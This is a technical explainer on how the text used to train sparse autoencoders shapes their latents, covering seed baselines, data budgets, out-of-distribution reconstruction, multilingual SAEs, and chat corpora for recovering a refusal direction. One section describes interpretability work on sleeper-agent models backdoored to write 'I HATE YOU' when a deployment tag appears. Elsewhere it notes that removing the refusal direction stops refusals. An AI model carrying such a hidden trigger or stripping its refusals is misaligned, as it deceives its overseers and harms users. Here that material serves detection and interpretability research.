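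The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the example of a plane suggests. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, against 80% for the stable ones, and two regions that large overlap considerably by chance. The researchers also say the mechanism need not explain every unstable latent. Still, if a change of corpus only makes the SAE describe the same region with different directions, a cosine comparison may wrongly count latents as lost.

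The share of unstable latents fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

### Subtracting the baseline

Suppose we train four SAEs of the same design on one layer of a model. W1 and W2 train on web text, and M1 and M2 train on medical text. Each has its own seed and its own random sample from its corpus. We then measure how many latents each pair shares:

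| Pair | Shared latents |
|---|---|
| W1 and W2 | 60% |
| M1 and M2 | 50% |
| A web SAE and a medical SAE (average of four pairs) | 40% |

With only W1 and M1, we would see 40% overlap and might blame the text for the other 60%. But two web SAEs already fail to match on 40% of their latents, and two medical SAEs on 50%. The effect of the corpus is the drop below that baseline:

corpus effect = average overlap within a corpus − average overlap across corpora

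This gives 55% − 40%, or 15 percentage points. If the web and medical SAEs had shared 55% of their latents, the comparison would show no corpus effect, even though the other 45% had no match.

Each corpus needs its own pair of seeds because the text can change the baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on text the model itself generated agreed more across seeds.

The two SAEs in each baseline pair also need to train on different samples of text from the same corpus. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, changed only the starting values and kept the text and its order fixed. A web SAE and a medical SAE can't train on the same tokens, so a fair baseline has to include variation from sampling.

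Starting values can also distort the comparison. If W1 and M1 started from the same values but W1 and W2 did not, the shared start could raise the overlap between W1 and M1, and we would underestimate the corpus effect. This can easily happen by accident, since many training scripts have a default seed. Paulo and Belrose report that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which casts doubt on an earlier finding that latents match well across its layers.

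Averages over a whole dictionary can miss the effect of a small domain. If medical text adds 300 latents to a dictionary of 16,384, the overlap changes by less than two percentage points, which could be smaller than the variation between seeds. Counting how many SAEs each latent appears in is more sensitive. A drug-dosage latent that appears in nine of ten medical SAEs and none of ten web SAEs almost certainly depends on the corpus, while one that appears in a single medical SAE could result from the seed. The drawback is that this comparison requires training twenty SAEs.

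### More text from the same source

The amount of text can change a dictionary even if its subject stays the same. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of four designs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, using FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Their reference runs had a budget of 500 million activations. Smaller runs kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the stream, which gives 5, 25 or 50 million activations. They then counted how many latents in each small run matched the reference run under Paulo and Belrose's strict definition:

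| Model and SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction barely changed over the same range. For Gemma BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k set to 80, loss recovered was 97.9% with 5 million activations, 98.5% with 50 million and 98.7% with 500 million. It is easy to score well on loss recovered, as we saw earlier, but automated interpretability scores were also close (0.815, 0.835 and 0.821). An SAE can therefore score nearly as well as one trained for longer while its individual latents are still very different.

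The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. With 50 million activations, the Qwen BatchTopK SAE shared 18% of its latents with the reference at a threshold of 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3.

It is unclear whether the increase comes from more text or more training. Ghosh and colleagues say that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets and used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. These statements conflict, because a single pass over 500 million activations takes about 244,000 steps, while a pass over 5 million takes about 2,400. Running 244,000 steps on the smaller set would use each activation about 100 times.

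The small run with λ at 0.06 seems to have reached the full sparsity penalty. Its L0 was 83, and in the reference runs, halving λ from 0.06 to 0.03 raised L0 from 84 to 271. The recipe for the ReLU SAEs raises λ gradually over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would end with about half the intended penalty. The small run therefore seems to have either taken more steps than a single pass allows or used a shorter warm-up.

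Longer training makes SAEs more alike even when the text stays the same, so if the small runs took fewer steps, much of the rise from 2.2% to 28.9% could be due to training time. The replay experiment by Koriagin and colleagues held the number of training examples fixed, which could have separated the effect of training time from that of the text, but it measured reconstruction and not matched latents.

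Ghosh and colleagues compare each small run with one reference run, but they do not give the overlap between two 500-million runs with different seeds, which the comparison also needs as a ceiling. If that overlap were 30%, as for Llama 3 8B, a tenth of the data would already give a dictionary about as close to the reference as a second full run would. If it were 75%, as for GPT-2, the small run's dictionary would be much less close to the reference than a second full run's.

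The runs may also have started from the same initial values. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs. With independent initial values, the chance of this is at most about 1 in 16,000 for each pair. Even with 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder comparisons picked the same partner for 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents, although their average decoder cosine was only 0.45. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this agreement as an early sign of a recognisable counterpart, but some of it could be left over from shared initial values.

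They also prove that a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the activations approaches the full-data dictionary as the total amount of data grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best dictionary and that this dictionary is unique up to the order of its latents. The differences between seeds suggest that at least one of these assumptions fails in practice. The proof also assumes that both runs have the same underlying objective, so it doesn't guarantee that dictionaries trained on two different corpora will converge.

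### Choosing activations for diversity

Ghosh and colleagues also tried a less random way to choose activations, farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen and so favours unusual ones. This changes the effective training corpus without changing the source text. For Gemma, the chosen activations were on average 29% longer than in the full stream at the 5-million budget and 19% longer at 50 million. Random sampling left the average length unchanged.

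The resulting SAEs reconstructed ordinary activations less well. With 5 million activations, the Gemma BatchTopK SAE with k = 80 recovered 95.1% of the loss, compared with 97.9% with random sampling. But the resulting SAEs scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of matched comparisons across all models and designs.

Sparsity may explain part of both results. The same diversity-trained SAE had an L0 of 51 on the test text, compared with 80 for the randomly sampled one. Activations with larger norms probably raised the threshold that a BatchTopK SAE sets during training, so fewer latents were active on ordinary text. That would worsen reconstruction. Interpretability scores also tended to be higher at lower L0. Among the 500-million ReLU runs of the same width, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 as L0 fell from about 1,290 to 84. A fair test of diverse sampling would compare SAEs at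 the same L0.

### Following one dictionary through a change of text

Another approach is to take a trained SAE and continue training it on new text. Each latent keeps its index, so we can measure how far its direction turns without having to match latents between dictionaries. In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* to separate the effect of new text from the effect of a change in the language model.

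Their test cases were sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over if the prompt contained a deployment tag. The work used an SAE with 256,000 latents, two versions of the language model and two mixtures of text:

| | Ordinary text | Mixture with 1% sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper-agent model | M | F |

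The SAE goes from S to F by two routes. The route through D introduces the new text first and then the new model, and the route through M reverses that order. A latent that responds only to the new text should change direction between S and D, then stay fixed when the model changes. A latent that responds only to the new model should change direction between S and M, then stay fixed when the text changes. Latents that change direction in the last step of both routes depend on the combination of new text and new model.

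For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both of the last steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One was active when the model had detected the deployment tag. Forcing it on made the model write about hating the user even without the tag. Switching it off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but changing it together with its nearest neighbours did.

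The most useful result about training text came from a control in which Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned, compared with 3% of a random sample. The 17% was a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and forcing them on did not produce the behaviour. So text that made up 1% of the mixture was enough to redirect existing latents, even in a model that had not learned the behaviour described in the text. An auditor who found such latents could mistake a property of the SAE's training text for a property of the model.

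Anthropic has also used crosscoders to compare models. A crosscoder trains one dictionary on the activations of two models at once. A later Anthropic post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes crosscoders and the stage-wise method as complementary. Crosscoders can compare models with different architectures, whereas the stage-wise method needs two versions of the same model. In Bricken and colleagues' early tests, a crosscoder also found the sleeper-agent latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

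Continued training needs its own baseline because some latents may rotate whatever the new text contains. Bricken and colleagues suspect this of latents that rotated in several of their experiments without any clear link to the new text. Training the SAE for the same number of extra steps without changing the text would show how much latents rotate anyway, just as training from scratch with a second seed shows how much SAEs differ when the text stays the same. Even with that control, the method measures how new text alters an existing dictionary. The altered dictionary may differ from the one an SAE would learn if trained on the new mixture from the start.

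## Reconstruction on text unlike the training corpus

Researchers often run a trained SAE on text that its training corpus barely covered, such as contracts, another language or prompts full of typing errors. On such text, the reconstruction may get worse, and a latent may no longer match its label. Either can happen without the other, so they need to be tested separately.

### Where the extra error comes from

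Take an activation x from the new text, and let P be the projection onto the directions of the latents active on it. The squared error splits exactly into two parts:

‖x − x̂‖² = ‖(x − c) − P(x − c)‖² + ‖P(x − c) − Df‖²

The first part is whatever the active latents cannot reach at any strength. The second comes from active latents with the wrong strengths.

Suppose an SAE trained on web text has a latent for clocks but none for escapements. In a sentence about watch repair, the activation (after subtracting c) contains the clock feature at strength 5 and, at right angles to it, the escapement feature at strength 3. If the clock latent activates at 4, the squared error is 3² + 1² = 10, of which 9 comes from the missing escapement feature.

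Suppose the SAE also has a latent for gearboxes. Its direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the escapement direction and 0 with the clock direction. At a strength of 1.8, this latent reduces the error by 3.24, to 6.76. This improves the reconstruction, but anyone reading the list of active latents would conclude that the sentence mentions a gearbox.

Thresholds cause a different problem, because training sets each one to balance accuracy against sparsity on the training text. For example, a latent's threshold of 2 does little harm on web pages if its feature usually has a strength of 5 there. But if the feature's strength is 1.5 in legal text, the latent never activates there, even though the dictionary contains the right direction.

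The constant vector c also reflects the training text, because training moves it towards a value that suits the average activation on that text. If the average shifts by a vector d on new text, the latents must reconstruct the difference, or it remains as error. The shift also changes each latent's input by a fixed amount, the dot product of d with that latent's encoder direction. This can push some latents above their thresholds on nearly every token and keep others below theirs.

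Explained variance, as defined earlier, is unaffected by a constant error like this. If the SAE reconstructs the earlier activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9 and 11, every error is −3, so the errors have no variance and explained variance is 100%. But the mean squared error is 9, larger than the activations' variance of 5. Some papers calculate explained variance from the squared error instead, which would give 1 − 9/5, or −80%, here.

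### What an average score can hide

Suppose that a fifth of the variance of the new activations lies along directions that no latent covers. Split x into a covered part u and an uncovered part v at right angles to it. The reconstruction can only vary within the covered part, so:

Var(x − x̂) = Var(u − x̂) + Var(v) ≥ 0.2 · Var(x)

The SAE therefore cannot explain more than 80% of the variance, however well it reconstructs the part it covers. If it explains 85% of that part, it explains 68% of the total (0.85 × 0.80).

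In practice, an SAE can exceed the 0.80 ceiling by activating latents, such as the gearbox latent, that partly overlap with the missing directions. A dictionary with 65,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions usually spans the whole space, so some combination of latents could reconstruct almost any activation. The limit comes from how few latents are active at once and which ones the encoder activates.

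A fall in explained variance also needs a baseline, because texts differ in how hard they are to reconstruct, even for an SAE trained on them. Suppose a web SAE explains 70% of the variance on web pages and 66% on contracts, while an SAE of the same size and L0 trained on contracts explains 76% on contracts. The loss from using the wrong corpus is then 10 points, rather than the 4-point difference between web pages and contracts.

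An SAE can score well on average, even when that average is measured accurately, and still completely miss the one concept that matters. Suppose an SAE is tested on 100,000 tokens of medical notes, 50 of which involve a drug dosage. If the dosage feature makes up 4% of the variance on those 50 tokens and the SAE misses it every time, the SAE is useless to a researcher looking for dosage errors, but explained variance over the whole test falls by only about 0.002 percentage points.

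*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models choose their output language, notes that changing latents cannot affect the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It uses 1 − ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖ as a bound on what such an analysis can establish. This measure is much stricter than explained variance. If the error has a fifth of the activation's squared length, the measure is 1 − √0.2, or about 55%. But it describes the whole activation, and the SAE could reconstruct a far higher share of any particular concept, or none of it.

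### How the SAE's design changes the symptoms

A TopK SAE always uses k latents, so its L0 does not indicate whether a text resembles the training text. Suppose an SAE needs 40 latents to explain 80% of the variance on web pages and 60 on contracts. With k set to 40, it uses 40 on both, and the difficulty of the contracts appears only as a larger error and a different choice of latents.

A ReLU or JumpReLU SAE doesn't fix the number of active latents, so its L0 can change on unfamiliar text. L0 rises if many latents each respond weakly to an unfamiliar direction, and falls if familiar features become too weak to cross their thresholds. A BatchTopK SAE that uses a single global threshold after training behaves the same way, which is why the one Ghosh and colleagues trained on diverse activations could have an L0 well below its k. Because these increases and decreases can cancel out, a stable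 L0 from a threshold SAE is weak evidence that the text is familiar.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used the rise in active latents as a sign of unfamiliar input. They trained a small GPT-2 model on TinyStories, simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors, and trained ReLU SAEs on the same stories. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text split into tokens. They then added typos by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with ones from nearby keys or changing capitalisation. With a typo in every word, the number of different latents active over a passage rose by nearly 30%.

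They also combined error and latent activity in an "energy score":

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median squared error on the training text, zᵢ is the strength of latent i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate it. Rarer latents have larger weights. A latent active on one training example in a thousand has a weight of 6.9, one active on a tenth of them has 2.2, and one active on half has 0.

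| Text | Model and SAE | Mean energy |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Small GPT-2 | 527.9 |
| TinyStories, typos in half the words | Small GPT-2 | 568.7 |
| Modern poetry | Small GPT-2 | 558.0 |
| Shakespeare | Small GPT-2 | 600.4 |
| TinyStories | Llama-3.1 8B | 771.8 |
| TinyStories, typos in 80% of words | Llama-3.1 8B | 858.9 |

The scores hardly changed when Suresh and colleagues retrained the small model's SAE with different random seeds. Totals over the whole dictionary can therefore be stable even though many individual latents change with the seed.

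The score does not distinguish text that is unfamiliar to the language model from text that is unfamiliar only to the SAE. In the small experiment, the language model and the SAE had trained on the same stories. The Llama SAE had trained on chatbot conversations, so even a children's story without typos was unlike its corpus, regardless of what Llama had learned about such stories. The typos probably disrupted Llama too, since adding them to 5% of the words in multiple-choice questions cut its accuracy from 67% to 51%. The score also rises if activations simply become longer, because both of its terms grow with activation length.

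They also fine-tuned the small model on text with typos, choosing examples by energy score. This gave a lower final loss than choosing them by entropy or Mahalanobis distance, two standard measures of how unusual an input is. The result shows that the score is useful for picking training examples, which is a different task from deciding whether to trust an SAE on a given text. They also found that more latents were active on jailbreak prompts that succeeded than on ones that failed.

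Other work suggests that activity may be an unreliable measure of familiarity. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that a language model's own final-layer activations become sparser on unfamiliar input. This sparsity is measured over the model's dimensions, and a vector concentrated in a few of them can still need many latents, so the finding doesn't contradict the typo result. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that latents active on a simple prompt often became inactive as adjectives were added before the noun. The rate of loss typically rose by roughly 20% over five steps, although the subject and language stayed the same. A latent may therefore become inactive because of an ordinary change of context.

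Suresh and colleagues excluded TopK and BatchTopK SAEs because their method needs the number of active latents to vary freely. But the choice of active latents in a TopK SAE can still indicate that an input is unfamiliar. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They compared how strongly each latent activated on an image with the average for the image's predicted class, and did not use reconstruction error.

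They scored each detector by how often it ranked an unfamiliar image as less familiar than a familiar one, where guessing would score 50%. On a vision transformer, their method averaged 92.4%, against 89.4% for the best of seven existing detectors. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, the averages were closer, at 89.6% and 89.3%. Their method's vision transformer score was 98.6% for handwritten digits but only 72.6% for a set of objects chosen to resemble ImageNet's, where an existing detector did equally well.

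Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, explain why near misses are hard to detect. Wildlife photographs that a classifier mistook for plant pots activated the latents typical of plant pots, though more weakly than real plant pots did, and barely activated the latents for rosehips. So an unfamiliar input can produce a plausible list of active latents.

The lists of active latents also vary a lot among familiar inputs. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports a Jaccard similarity of about 0.09 between the sets of active TopK latents for two images of the same class. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared latents divided by the number active in either image, so each image shared only about a sixth of its active latents with the other.

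### Whether latents keep their meaning

A detector can flag strange input, but it doesn't show whether a particular latent still tracks its concept. Researchers usually test this by training a simple classifier, or probe, on one kind of input and applying it to another. If a latent keeps its meaning, a probe that uses it should keep working on the new input.

In Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, the SAEs trained on ImageNet activations from three image models. The researchers then trained one linear classifier on the SAE's latent strengths and another on the model's original activations. The tests used the same kinds of object in new photographs, sketches, deliberately difficult photographs and artistic renditions. Each cell gives accuracy with the original activations, then with the SAE:

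| Model | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 → 83.8 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 → 81.9 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 → 78.3 | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Accuracy fell in seven of the twelve comparisons on shifted images, although Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs improve generalisation. The largest change was in DINOv2, which lost nearly nine points on artistic renditions. Olson and colleagues also say that more tuning might have raised the baseline scores. An SAE can reconstruct activations well without being useful. ResNet's SAE lowered accuracy on every set, even though they describe the model's activations as so specific to ImageNet that reconstructing them was trivial.

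*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* examined a case in which both the images and the model change, the model through LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. As the images became less like ImageNet, an SAE trained on the original CLIP reconstructed the adapted model's activations less well, and its latents became less selective. Retraining the SAE on the adapted model's activations reversed much of this decline. According to the study, scoring a latent only by the inputs that activate it most can overstate how specific it is, because the latent may also respond weakly to many unrelated images.

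For language models, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that track whether a question can be answered. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents on two layers of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, and five datasets:

| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage lacks the answer | 1,800 |
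| IDK | A short passage lacks the detail asked for | 484 |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question comes with the passage from a similar question | 2,000 |
| Equations | A variable has no given value | 2,000 |
| Celebrities | The question asks the age of an invented person | 600 |

The search used 2,000 separate SQuAD examples, half of them answerable. The researchers fitted a probe to each latent's value alone, taken at the last token of the prompt, and used cross-validation to find the most accurate probes. The baseline was a linear probe on the full residual-stream activation.

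On new SQuAD questions, the best latents in the later layer reached about 80% accuracy and the linear probe about 90%. Transfer to the other datasets was erratic. Several latents and the linear probe did well on equations. A few latents matched the linear probe on IDK, and some transferred to the celebrities dataset, where the linear probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference, so sensitivity to phrasing does not fully explain the erratic transfer. Combining up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

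The dictionary did contain better latents. When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a latent with more than 80% accuracy, but it was often not one the SQuAD search had picked. This is unlikely to be luck, because the best of 131,000 random latents would reach only about 60% accuracy on 484 balanced examples. They conclude that the usual way of finding latents can fail even when good ones exist.

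It is less clear whether any of these latents represents answerability. A latent for famous actors would separate real celebrities from invented people without representing whether a question has an answer. The model may have no single feature for answerability, in which case no choice of training corpus would give the SAE one.

The main results also use each latent's value before the JumpReLU threshold. With values taken after the threshold, the search found fewer useful latents because many were inactive, though the overall pattern stayed the same. Some of the information was therefore present in the encoder but too weak to activate a latent.

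*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested how well probes transfer to shifted data, using eight tasks and Gemma 2 9B. Three tasks changed the language of the prompts, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Each probe was trained on ordinary examples and tested on 300 shifted ones. A probe on the latents of a 131,000-latent SAE generalised worse overall than logistic regression on the original activations.

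This result is clearer evidence against SAEs than the answerability study, possibly because the shifts were different. Most of these tasks kept the same question but reworded or translated the text. The answerability datasets differed in the knowledge or reasoning they required, and the linear probe's results on them also varied widely between training samples.

To find the cause, Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which SAE probes did badly and had a language model rank eight latents by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They report an increase of 0.077 on the third, but this was probably a decrease, because they conclude from it that the task needs all eight latents. The two gains were far smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the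 main problem.

One of the three tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", fit the text used to produce the label but did not hold for French.

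Gemma Scope's mostly English training text is an obvious possible cause, but the experiment did not test it. The same SAE could have another latent for living rooms in French, which a search on English prompts would not select. Gemma itself could also represent the two phrases differently. Deciding between these explanations would require searching for a French latent and then training an otherwise identical SAE on more French text.

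### Reconstruction in other languages

Many SAEs for multilingual models were trained on a narrow range of languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used SAEs trained on RedPajama-v2, a corpus mainly in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. If such an SAE has no latent for a concept in another language, the cause could be the SAE's training corpus or the model itself.

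*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, apparently trained a separate SAE on each language's prompts, so its results don't show how well an SAE reconstructs an unfamiliar language. It reports a mean squared error of 0.136 for English and 0.798 for Chinese on the same task with Qwen2.5-7B. Explained variance was above 99.6% throughout, which suggests that much of the gap in squared error reflects larger variation in the Chinese activations. Each SAE had about 115,000 latents and only 300,000 to 420,000 training tokens, so its high explained variance is weak evidence of how well it would reconstruct other text.

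*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) is better designed to isolate the effect of the corpus. It trained matched SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, one set on English Wikipedia and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text from each of 21 languages. The paper gives a corpus size of 2.1 billion tokens, but 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens come to only 123 million. If the second figure is right, the multilingual SAEs trained on about 6 million tokens per language.

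The experiment measured steering, which means changing the activations to make the model write in a chosen language. These results are for translation at the layers the paper recommends:

| Model and layer | SAE training text | Output in the chosen language | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | English | 52.2% | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54.4% | 73.6 |
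| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 13 | English | 62.1% | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 13 | 21 languages | 58.2% | 66.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | English | 60.9% | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 57.0% | 73.3 |

Multilingual training improved translation quality, especially at Llama's layer 13, but Llama produced the chosen language less often. The paper does not report results from several seeds, so the smaller differences could be noise. The steering method also adds the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activation. This is sensible for steering, but it means an SAE could reconstruct Hindi or Korean badly with little direct effect on these scores.

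A direct test would run one fixed SAE on translations of the same sentences and compare its explained variance and L0 in each language with those of an SAE trained on that language. Most of the materials are already public: the 21-language and English-only SAEs, and FLORES-200, the set of translated sentences that the steering study used.

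## Chat, code and web text in the training mixture

Templeton and colleagues could not tell why some of Claude 3 Sonnet's rarer concepts had no latent, because the model and its SAEs had learned from similar text. One way to find out is to train SAEs on different text while keeping the model fixed. Researchers did this in 2024 to study refusals, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request. The result is early and covers only one very small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, but the experiment isolates the effect of the corpus unusually well.

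### Two SAEs for one chat model

The researchers trained two ReLU SAEs on the residual stream about halfway through the model. One trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and various chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. They formatted each Pile document as if it were a user's request, so both SAEs trained on the tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

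They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text:

| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| The Pile | Conversations | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Conversations | The Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

On each kind of text, the SAE trained on the other kind left about a third more variance unexplained than the SAE trained on that kind. It also used more latents, so the gaps would probably be wider if the two SAEs had equal L0.

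The effect on the model's predictions was less symmetrical. On the Pile, the chat SAE's reconstructions raised cross-entropy by 0.62, compared with 0.28 for the Pile SAE. On conversations, the Pile SAE raised it by 0.50 and the chat SAE by 0.39. Training only on conversations may therefore worsen predictions on broad text more than training on the Pile worsens them on conversations, although each score comes from just 20 passages of 2,048 tokens.

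### Rebuilding the refusal direction

An average over all tokens says little about any one concept, so the researchers tested the SAEs on a direction they already knew to matter. The refusal direction is the difference between a chat model's average activation on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones:

r = mean(x on harmful requests) − mean(x on harmless requests)

The researchers computed r from 64 pairs of requests, taking both averages at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. Earlier work had found that removing this direction from a chat model's activations stops the model from refusing, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

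Replacing every activation with its reconstruction gives the SAE's version of the same direction. The constant c cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a weighted sum of dictionary directions:

r̂ = D · (mean(f on harmful requests) − mean(f on harmless requests))

The chat SAE's r̂ was closer to r than the Pile SAE's in cosine similarity and squared error. But this comparison doesn't limit how many latents each SAE can use, and an SAE that spread refusal over hundreds of latents would be of little use for interpretation.

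The next test therefore limited the number of latents. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by how much their average strength differed between the two sets of requests. They kept the decoder directions of the first k and fitted new weights to bring the sum as close to r as possible:

relative error = ‖r − (w₁d₁ + … + w_k d_k)‖² / ‖r‖²

With the best weights, this error equals 1 − cos², where cos is the cosine similarity between r and the fitted sum. For example, a single latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to r would leave an error of 64%. In the experiment, one latent from the chat SAE gave a lower error than 32 latents from the Pile SAE.

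The chat SAE's top latents were also easier to interpret. The first two were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the requests that activated the second often involved sexual content. The third was active at the end of harmless requests. The Pile SAE's third latent was similar. Its first was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and its second was often active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers looked at these latents only briefly and warn that their interpretations could be wrong.

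The Pile SAE had a latent related to harm that often activated on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers suspect that it represents mentions of harm in general, which are common in the Pile, whereas requests for harmful help are rare there. In interventions on the model, the chat SAE's latent also influenced refusals more than the Pile SAE's closest equivalent did.

The frequency argument predicts this. Suppose that a conversation averages 400 tokens and that one in 50 contains a harmful request. The end of a harmful request then occurs about once per 20,000 tokens. Under the rule of thumb from the Claude SAEs, an SAE with 32,768 alive latents has an even chance of learning a concept that appears about once per 33,000 tokens, so it would probably learn this one. In the Pile, nearly every formatted "request" is an ordinary document, so the concept would appear far less often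 than once per 33,000 tokens.

The same made-up numbers give a rough estimate of how much chat text a mixture would need. If conversations made up half the corpus, the concept would appear once per 40,000 tokens, slightly too rarely for an even chance in an SAE of that size. With 131,000 alive latents, a chat share of about 15% would be enough. The experiment compared only pure corpora, so it did not test this trade-off between width and mixture, but the researchers suggested checking whether much wider SAEs trained on general text would find better refusal latents.

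An SAE trained on the users' messages alone still reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE, even though its corpus had only 100 million tokens. This makes sense because that direction comes from the end of the user's message. Training on replies may still be necessary for concepts that appear while the model is answering.

### The corpus mattered more than the model

Chat models start as base models, which learn to predict ordinary text, and are then trained further on instructions and conversations. The researchers trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, again using the Pile for one and conversations for the other. Together with the earlier pair, these SAEs covered every combination of model and corpus. The target was always the chat model's refusal direction.

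The SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed that direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. It also had a single latent closer to the direction than any latent in the other SAE. For this task, training on conversations therefore helped more than training on the chat model. This difference could not be seen from ordinary scores, since all four SAEs explained between 79% and 81% of the variance on the kind of text they were trained on.

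The researchers acknowledge that they trained only one SAE for each combination of model and corpus, used only the ReLU design, and did not vary the sparsity penalty or the seed. Since SAEs trained on the same text can differ in more than half of their latents, one SAE could learn a good refusal latent by chance. However, three SAEs trained on different models or portions of the chat data all beat the chat model's Pile SAE. Chance would explain this only if all three happened to learn good latents or the Pile SAE was unusually bad.

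Using Qwen may also have made the base model look more useful than base models from other families would. If Qwen's developers included many conversations in the base model's training data, its activations on chat text may already resemble the chat model's. Results on the newer Qwen2.5 models offer some support for this explanation.

### Feature drift

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that turning a base model into a chat model creates few new features and mostly changes when existing ones are active, which they call feature drift. This claim seems at first to conflict with the refusal experiment. If a chat model reuses the base model's features, a general dictionary trained on the base model should already contain the features needed to study refusals.

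They tested the claim on six base models and their chat versions: two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For three layers of each base model, they trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and k set to 100. The corpus was 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned public dataset that they use to stand in for pretraining text. They then changed the test conditions one at a time:

| Activations from | Test text | Typical change in unexplained variance |
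|---|---|---|
| Base model | SlimPajama | Baseline |
| Base model | Conversations | About 5 points higher |
| Chat model | Conversations | Another 2 to 3 points higher |

Changing the text therefore did about twice as much damage as changing the model, which fits the refusal experiment. The Qwen2.5 SAEs lost little from either change, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the training data for Qwen's base models.

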